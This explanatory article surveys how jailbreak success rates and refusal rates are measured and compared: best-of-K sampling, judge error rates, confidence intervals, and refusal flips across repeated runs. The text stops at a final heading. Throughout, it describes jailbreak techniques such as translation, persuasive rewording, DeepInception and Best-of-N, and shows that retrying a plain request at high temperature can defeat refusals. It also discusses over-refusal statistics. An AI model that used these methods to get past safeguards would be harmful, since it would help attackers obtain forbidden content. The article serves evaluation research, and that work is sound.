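# How Jailbreak and Refusal Results Vary with Prompts, Scaffolds and Model Versions

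## Jailbreaks, refusals and the rates that measure them

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests in ordinary language. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers, and researchers call such a response a refusal. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks only reword the request, while others come from a second model that revises its attempt after every answer. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that jailbreaks appeared soon after developers began this safety work and have remained a problem since.

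Researchers measure this behaviour mainly with two percentages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that an attack obtained the forbidden answer. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A high refusal rate is desirable for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, where it is called over-refusal. The best-known test of over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops, and 200 similar questions that are unsafe. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to report safety and over-refusal together, because a model can look safe simply by declining more requests. Anthropic reported an example of this trade-off in June 2026, when its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also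 over-refused more.

Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests at release, and use them to check whether a new model holds up better than the last. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 91.5% on its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Government institutes use similar rates to compare models across companies and countries. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Academic papers on attacks use ASRs to argue that a new attack or defence beats older ones. In *Comparison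 requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) doubt that the published rates support many of these conclusions.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) ran a small test of whether a model that refuses harmful chemistry questions still refuses them once it is built into a research assistant.

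They began with 50 requests from an existing collection, each asking how to make a chemical compound more harmful. Here and below, "request" means the question before anyone adds anything to it. Fifty is near the low end of the usual range. Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, but that researchers often test only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts.

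A model can receive the same request in different forms. Lee and colleagues sent every request as written, and then again in adversarial forms, one of which presents it through a scientific persona. A template is a fixed wording into which an evaluator inserts different requests, such as a role-play introduction that stays the same for all 50 requests.

Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets one program send text to another over the internet, and they have to name the model they want. The name can refer to a snapshot, which is one frozen version of a model, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point at different snapshots. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records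 three updates to the snapshot behind the alias "chat-latest" between August and November 2026, so a researcher who tested "chat-latest" in September and again in December would have tested different models under one name. Even with a snapshot, Anthropic warns, the safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change while its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay the same.

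Users may reach a model's API through a scaffold, the software around the model that shapes its inputs and actions. A scaffold can include system prompts (standing instructions that the operator sets), tools, loops that call the model repeatedly, and helper agents. Lee and colleagues, who call this an "agent harness", compared four OpenAI models on their own with the same models inside five scaffolds for chemistry and biomedical research.

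A model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next, because most systems pick each word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how strongly they favor the most likely words. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.6 and, outside their adaptive attack, collected three responses to every request in each condition.

A judge, which can be a rule, a person or another model, then decides whether each response counts as a success or a refusal. Lee and colleagues used three judges, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two gave a yes-or-no verdict and one scored harmfulness on a five-point scale. The XSTest researchers labelled the responses by hand.

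When GPT-5.2 received the requests as written, without a scaffold, the judges found harmful answers in 1.3% of responses (2 of 150). Inside a scaffold called ChemToolAgent, they found them in 15.3% (23 of 150). These are one-shot rates, the chance of success on a single response. In their main results, Lee and colleagues instead report the share of requests for which at least one of the three responses was harmful. By that best-of-three count, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 2% without the scaffold to 20% with it. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they estimate different quantities, or estimands.

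### Why the refusal rate is not one minus the ASR

Some responses are neither refusals nor successful attacks, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% does not imply a refusal rate of 97%. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, the model may decline or give instructions that work. It may also write three paragraphs on the history of locks, recommend a method that could not work, or name the tools without explaining how to use them. None of these last three responses is a plain refusal. Few judges would count the history or the unworkable method as a successful attack, and judges would probably split over the list of tools. XSTest accounts for such cases by sorting responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which is any mixture of the other two.

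Responses that are neither harmful nor explicit refusals can outnumber either of those groups. Lee and colleagues sent their 50 requests, three times each and without any template or scaffold, to GPT-6-Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model. The judges found harmful answers in 2.7% of the responses, and a keyword search found explicit refusals in 46.0%, so at least 77 of the 150 responses were neither. Putting the same model inside a scaffold called DrugAgent cut refusals to 8.7%, but the ASR, at 1.3%, did not rise.

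It is unclear what those leftover responses contained, since the rates come from different evaluators. A keyword search can miss a polite refusal that avoids the usual phrases, and some answers may have been incomplete or technically wrong. If most were incomplete or wrong, the low ASR is little reassurance, because Lee and colleagues doubt that technical errors will keep preventing harmful help as models improve. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) classifies XSTest responses with a language model instead of keywords, and instructs it to count a courteous explanation that redirects the user as a refusal. The paper reports that one of its training methods led to refusals on 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones.

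For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the Chinese model 30 malicious hacking requests, with and without public jailbreaks. Model graders marked which responses were fully compliant. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each response contained, because a jailbroken model may answer and still give nothing useful. The most effective jailbreak tended to lower the level of detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

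The meaning of "refusal" also varies. For static jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the proportion of attacks in which the model "successfully refused to provide unsafe assistance". This seems closer to one minus the attack success rate than to a count of explicit refusals, and it is unclear how an evasive answer would be counted. For ordinary harmful requests, OpenAI instead uses the safe completion rate, which requires only that nothing in the response breaks its policies.

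### The error margin on a single rate

A test covers finitely many requests, so its result depends partly on which ones happen to be in it. The usual way to express this treats each request as one toss of a biased coin. If an attack succeeds on a proportion *p* of *n* requests, the standard error of that proportion is

SE = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score and gives the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

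If 50 of 200 requests succeed, the success rate is 25%. The standard error is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 200, or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 31%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many requests, so an evaluator who wants a margin of plus or minus 3 points needs 800.

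The normal approximation works poorly near zero, where the safest models score. One success in 50 requests gives an ASR of 2% with an interval from −2% to 6%, though a rate can't be negative. Beyer and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and always stays between 0 and 100%. For one success in 50, it runs from roughly 0.05% to 10.6%, so a reported ASR of 2% is compatible with a true rate of 10%.

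Intervals of this kind estimate the rate the same test would give on other requests of the same kind, with everything else unchanged. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The ordinary interval suits the wider population but is too wide for the fixed set.

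Some plus-or-minus figures measure only how much a rate changes when the same requests are run again. Lee and colleagues report a harmful-answer rate of 15.3% ± 1.8 for GPT-5.2 inside ChemToolAgent, where 1.8 is the standard error across three runs on the same 50 requests. All 23 harmful answers came from 10 requests, and these counts imply a standard error of at least 4.5 points for a new sample of requests.

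An error bar on a refusal rate covers only requests of the same kind as those tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on 10 longer tasks in which it had to build working exploits for software flaws, with no malicious purpose stated.

### What a test holds fixed

The evaluator chooses everything else about the test once and then keeps it fixed. The table lists the main choices, each with a setting that somebody has used.

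| Choice | What it covers | A setting in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Temperature, number and length of responses | Temperature 0.6, three responses per request (Lee and colleagues) |
| Wording | The exact words of each request | The request as written, or recast in the past tense (Lee and colleagues) |
| Template | The fixed text around the request | The most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, chosen separately for each model (CAISI) |
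| Scaffold | System prompt, tools, loops, helper agents | None, or one of five research scaffolds (Lee and colleagues) |
| Model version | Snapshot or alias, and how the host runs it | GLM-5.2's published weights, in a compressed format, on the evaluator's own servers (CAISI) |
| Judge | Who or what scores the responses, and by which rule | Three GPT-5.5 judges (Lee and colleagues) |

Evaluators do not always control these choices. For example, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so evaluators cannot run it at the 0.6 that Lee and colleagues used for their four models. The choices can also differ between hosts. CAISI cautions that testing GLM-5.2 through a commercial API instead of CAISI's own servers may give different results, especially on safeguards.

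The binomial interval does not account for any of the six rows. It measures sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing finitely many cases and that shrinks as the evaluator tests more. Heterogeneity means real differences in the true rate between templates, scaffolds, versions or studies. For example, an attack might succeed 25% of the time in one template and 40% of the time in another. With 200 requests in the first template, the evaluator gets an interval of about 19% to 31%. With 20,000 requests, the interval shrinks to about 24.4% to 25.6%, but the evaluator still learns nothing about the rate in the second template.

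The differences can be much larger than in this invented case. On the same 50 requests, sent as written, GPT-5.2's best-of-three ASR was 2% alone, 2% inside a scaffold called STELLA and 72% inside DrugAgent. Sampling error on 50 requests cannot plausibly explain a 70-point gap, and no one could have predicted the 72% from the 2% and its confidence interval. Statisticians describe this kind of spread by estimating the variance of the true rates, known as tau squared, and use it to calculate a prediction interval for the rate under a new template or scaffold.

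OpenAI reran its earlier models for the comparison tables in its GPT-6 Astra system card. It cautioned against comparing the new scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets had changed.

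## What a success rate estimates and how scoring changes it

As OpenAI's warning about its older system cards suggests, two attack success rates (ASRs) can share a name and format but measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft explain when researchers may compare them. Their framework comes from the social sciences, which have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence.

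### When two success rates are comparable

Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about future patients, so they treat both figures as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three in the other, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

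An ASR also estimates a population quantity, its estimand. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, three things define that quantity. The success criterion determines which responses count as the forbidden behaviour. The distribution of requests describes what attackers want, and the requests in a test are a sample from it. The attack conditions cover the rest, including the model's settings, what the attacker knows and how many tries they get. Two ASRs can support a claim that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, only if they meet two conditions, and error bars don't show whether they do. The estimands have to be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each ASR has to measure its own estimand accurately ("measurement validity").

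Two model versions' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable either. If the new version's training data included the benchmark's requests, the test would measure something different on that version than on the old one.

The requests themselves can also be a poor sample of the behavior they are meant to represent. In 2024 Junjie Chu and colleagues published a large comparison of jailbreaks based on 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these requests didn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Chu and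 colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, with ASRs above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those rates may largely reflect questions the models were allowed to answer.

The same doubt applies to many comparisons between risk areas. Test designers rarely match the difficulty of requests across categories, so a model may fail more often on hate speech than on fraud only because the hate speech requests were easier to get past it.

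### One response or the best of many

Researchers differ in how many tries they allow an attack on each request. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 for their new attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established attack called GCG. GCG got one response per request. Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 combinations of temperature and similar settings, and a scoring model picked one of them for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection step gives only a modestly lower rate than letting the judge see every response. The 89% is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the rate for a single response.

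The effect of extra tries follows from basic probability. Let *p* be the chance that a single response to a given request succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *K* responses are independent and *p* stays the same, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in *K* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, all the responses fail with probability 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the attack succeeds about 98% of the time. The table gives results for other values.

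| Success chance per response | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

The formula holds for one request at a time. Requests differ widely in *p*, so putting an average ASR into it gives the wrong answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the Generation Exploitation experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, using the same 100 requests, to see how much of the method's lead came from extra tries. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings made word choice more random, because the randomness gave more requests a small chance of success. They conclude that the settings did little on their own and that the gain came from combining random settings with many tries.

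In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested scored 88% on this model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different judges and 2.0 is twice the highest temperature that Huang and colleagues tried. Still, a jailbreak that reaches 60% with about 50 tries has not been shown to beat asking the plain question 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues want every paper that reports a best-of-*K* rate to include this baseline.

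The "best" result can also mean different things in different papers. If two templates each work on a different half of the requests, the best single template has an ASR of 50%, but the ASR is 100% if a request counts as a success when either template works on it. Chouldechova and colleagues found both quantities reported as "Top-1". CAISI's rate for the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks is the first kind.

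Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed that the number and arrangement of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. They tested eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on three small open-weight models, Llama 2, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while an attack called DeepInception scored 32% with one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. This limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. They ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance, though gaps of 32 and 50 points are much larger than the sampling error on 50 requests.

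Best-of-*K* is still a reasonable measure because most attackers can ask again, so for them it is closer to the real risk than a one-shot rate. Success rates are not comparable when *K* differs between them or when a paper does not state it. Chouldechova and colleagues report that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish.

### How judge errors change the rate

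Even when two estimands match, an imperfect judge can distort the rates. Two numbers describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge correctly counts a fraction TPR of the real successes, which make up *a* of all responses, and wrongly counts a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − *a*. On average, then,

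expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two equally unsafe systems. Attacks truly succeed half the time on both, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly. But the ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Out of 1,000 responses from each system, the judge would count 380 real successes and 80 false ones on the first, and 450 real and 150 false on the second.

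A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can run the formula backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* traces this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to a 1978 paper. In the notation used here, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, which recovers the true 50%. The error rates have to come from human-labelled responses that resemble the ones in the test. The correction also magnifies uncertainty. A 3-point error in the ASR becomes a 5-point error in the estimate if TPR − FPR is 0.6, and a 30-point error if the judge is close to guessing and the difference is only 0.1.

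False positives add up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successful. If its errors are independent and it scores 50 responses per request, it will mark at least one response as successful for about 39.5% of requests, even if every attack failed.

### Audits of automated judges

Nguyen and colleagues scored every attack in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, similar to how Lee and colleagues counted refusals. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the instructions of the StrongREJECT test to rate how specific and convincing each answer is. The table shows ASRs for four of the eight attacks,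 pooled over the three target models (150 cases each).

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automated refinement (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

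Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge. In a check of the 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. The classifier also disagrees with the model judge, as it is stricter about DeepInception and far more lenient about translation. These disagreements are harder to settle because nobody has checked either scorer against human labels for this task. Some of the attacks also used Qwen3-30B to guide their search, which may have favoured them when the same model scored the results.

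The same researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. On a single try, all three judges had given an ASR of 0%. With 100 tries, keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the model judge 50%, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Repetition did bring out real failures, but keyword matching gave more than double the hand-read rate, partly by counting incoherent text as a success.

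The choice of judge can change the ranking of models as well as attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues on two Anthropic models that are now obsolete. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a model judge it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Companies also rely on scanners, programs that send many known attacks to a model and report an ASR for each type. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied a popular scanner called Garak, most of whose judges are fixed rules. The study ran 25 categories of attack against three models and had both Garak's judges and a language model, Grok-4.1, score the same roughly 23,000 responses. Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the category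 where they disagreed most.

To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in those 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time, although Garak's rules did better in four categories. On 200 responses that one of the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5.2 matched the human label 93% of the time. The paper reports that ASRs can vary by up to ±33% with the judge. That margin is the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree, so it is a worst case, because false positives and missed successes partly cancel out.

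That cancellation also appears in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which reports more favourable results. Mu tested six widely used judges on 400 responses that people had labelled, and on 330 more with the explicit refusals removed. The best judge, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. However, its other scores imply that it marked about 85 responses as successes, of which about 30 were failures, and missed about 18 of the 73 real successes. It would therefore report an ASR of 26%, close to the true 22%, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were false.

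Mu notes a possible bias because each set of labels came from a paper that also introduced one of the six judges. JADES was one of these judges, though it led on both sets. The responses are also old, coming from GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 and earlier models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated judges much less reliable. The study combined 100 harmful requests with four open-weight models and five attack methods, one of which sends the request unchanged. People labelled 6,642 of the responses on a five-point scale, and the study counted anything from partial compliance upward as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four common judges were right only a little more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set, fell as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unchanged requests. Moving the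 cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" did not solve the problem. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they chose responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that one judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. The judge had therefore mislabelled every harmless example, and the sample left out easy cases such as plain refusals. Apparently only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) were harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The results are weak evidence of how well judges do on ordinary responses. But they matter a great deal for attacks that generate thousands of responses and succeed if the judge flags any of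 them, because the outcome then depends entirely on the flagged responses.

One such attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of the attacks shown, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful. This correction assumes that each request counted as successful has only one flagged response. A request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success, so the correction may understate the success of attacks that collect many. The researchers therefore recommend gathering several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They found that requiring several judges to agree was less useful because judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

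Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judge counts a response as a success only if three separate evaluations, all by GPT-5.4-mini, agree. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The miss rate was higher in biology (33%) than in cybersecurity (11.4%).

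With these error rates, the formula predicts an ASR of about 39% when attacks truly succeed half the time and about 3% when they succeed 1% of the time. The measured ASR is therefore too low for vulnerable models and too high for robust ones. Missed successes also affect the leaderboard's main measure, which counts a jailbreak as "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. If the judge misses a third of successes in biology regardless of the jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have found more jailbreaks than they counted.

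They argue that judge errors do not affect comparisons between models. The evidence is good for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the judge missed similar shares of successful attacks on each (24.7% and 23.0%). It is weaker for the Claude and GPT models. Attacks had rarely succeeded against them in earlier runs, so a random sample of 100 responses from each would contain few successes.

### Judges that change their verdicts

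A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. On borderline items, up to about half of the verdicts differed across 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of the seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba forced the judge to pick the most likely word every time. This partial fix may not be available on newer models, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting.

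Verdicts also vary between repeated trials in other kinds of judging. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), which is about judging in general rather than safety, found that GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 13.3% of repeated trials at a temperature of 1 and in 2.8% at 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier*, asked models which of two answers was safer and also saw votes change at a temperature of 0. They note that these changes may be reasonable, since they often mean the judge considers the two answers about equally safe. They advise repeating the judging and averaging the results.

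Averaging removes the random part of a judge's error but not the systematic part. In a one-shot test, random verdicts on borderline responses mainly make the rate noisier, because errors in the two directions partly offset each other. In a best-of-*K* test, random verdicts push the rate up, because a single verdict of success makes the attack count as successful.

### What a single success proves

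Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often serves as an existence proof rather than a measurement. One harmful response shows that a system can fail, whatever the sampling, the number of tries or the attack success rate. Their criticism applies when people use success rates to make comparisons.

An existence proof still needs accurate judging, because the success has to be real. A person can check this by reading the response, which takes much less work than labelling thousands of them. Reading is necessary because keyword matching can count incoherent answers as successes, as it did on Llama 2.

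Timm and colleagues argue that any universal jailbreak in a severe domain is a reason to improve safeguards, even if their judge missed others. This argument needs only one such jailbreak to exist. Claims that one model is safer than another, that a defence has helped or that a new attack beats an old one depend on how often attacks succeed. They therefore need success rates that estimate the same quantity and a judge whose errors are known for both sides of the comparison.

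An ASR of zero on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of several percent, so it does not prove that failures are absent. An attacker who can retry needs a much lower rate than that, since at 1% per response, 70 tries are enough for an even chance of success.

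## Repeated runs of the same request

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak that fails once may work on a retry. Researchers measure this variation by sending the same prompt many times and changing only the random draw, the decoding settings (such as temperature) or how the server processes the request. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Chat was asked 20 times, at temperature 0, to score a pseudo-scientific ethnonationalist claim. The model refused 6 times and gave a score the other 14. In a later test, it refused 3 times out of 20.

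### Why the same request gets different answers

The software that runs a model draws each word at random, so one early draw can determine whether the model refuses or answers. A reply usually becomes a refusal if it opens with "I can't" and an answer if it opens with "Sure".

Temperature changes how likely the model is to pick each word. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities, which raises the ratio of any two words' probabilities to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a word that begins a refusal is nine times as likely to open the response as one that begins to comply. It is then 81 times as likely at 0.5 and three times as likely at 2. If these were the only two possible opening words, the model would start to comply in 10% of runs at a temperature of 1, about 1% at 0.5 and 25% at 2.

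The same request sometimes gets different answers even at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely next word, because computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives a slightly different total depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the contents of a batch can change the order of the additions used to calculate each word's score. If two words are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues the reply from a different word.

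When the same request is repeated, the wording of the response changes much more often than the decision to refuse. In tests at a temperature of 0, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 12% to 58% of responses were identical across runs. The refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and changes from refusal to non-refusal nearly balanced changes the other way.

Models also differ in how consistently they respond to the same prompt. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. Responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

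### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed study of refusals across repeated runs. It tested four open-weight models, small by current standards at 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from two public collections. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A model judge labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

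Larsen says that a request "flips" if its responses do not all get the same label. The table shows how many requests flipped when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge.

| Model | All 20 runs | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

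A flip rate rises with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance for an unusual label. A request that gets an unusual label 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of flipping in five runs and an 18% chance in 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Larsen also calculates a stability index, the share of a request's responses that have its most common label. This index depends less on the number of runs. For example, a request with 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.938 to 0.965 across the four models, and 6.7% to 12.0% of requests scored below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for "unstable". So more than half of the requests that flipped had the same label on at least 16 of their 20 responses.

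Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. About 89% of them fell below the threshold, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern suggests that models' responses vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

Many flips also involved only partial compliance. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. For about 13% of model-request pairs, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. Larsen estimates that half of these pairs would take no more than two tries on average to produce full compliance.

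For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run matched the most common label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. When runs were compared only with others at the same temperature, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that single-run tests are not reliable enough.

Running each request only once is a bigger problem for claims about particular requests than for the overall refusal rate. A single run that mislabels 7.5% of requests does not put the overall rate off by 7.5 points, because some errors make the model look safer and others less safe. On average, one run per request gives the correct one-shot rate.

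### How the judge affects the flip rate

Some flips come from the judge. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rises from 27.3% to 32% on the same responses when the judge is Llama 3.1 70B instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only those responses, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the whole drop as judge error, since removing disputed responses also removes some that were borderline.

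For some requests, all five responses at a temperature of 0 were identical, so any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. It ran at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

Larsen worked alone, had no human labels, and tested only harmful requests without jailbreaks. The study therefore does not measure over-refusal, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

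The little evidence on newer commercial models suggests that most requests get a consistent response. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, ran 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt five times each on GPT-5.5. The model refused 48.4% of the combinations in all five runs, 44.1% in none, and 7.5% in some.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened 7,664 public prompts on each of six models and found that between 9 and 144 prompts per model (less than 2%) drew both refusals and compliance. The initial screening took only one response per prompt, so it probably missed prompts whose outcome rarely changes between runs.

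### Failure rates over many runs

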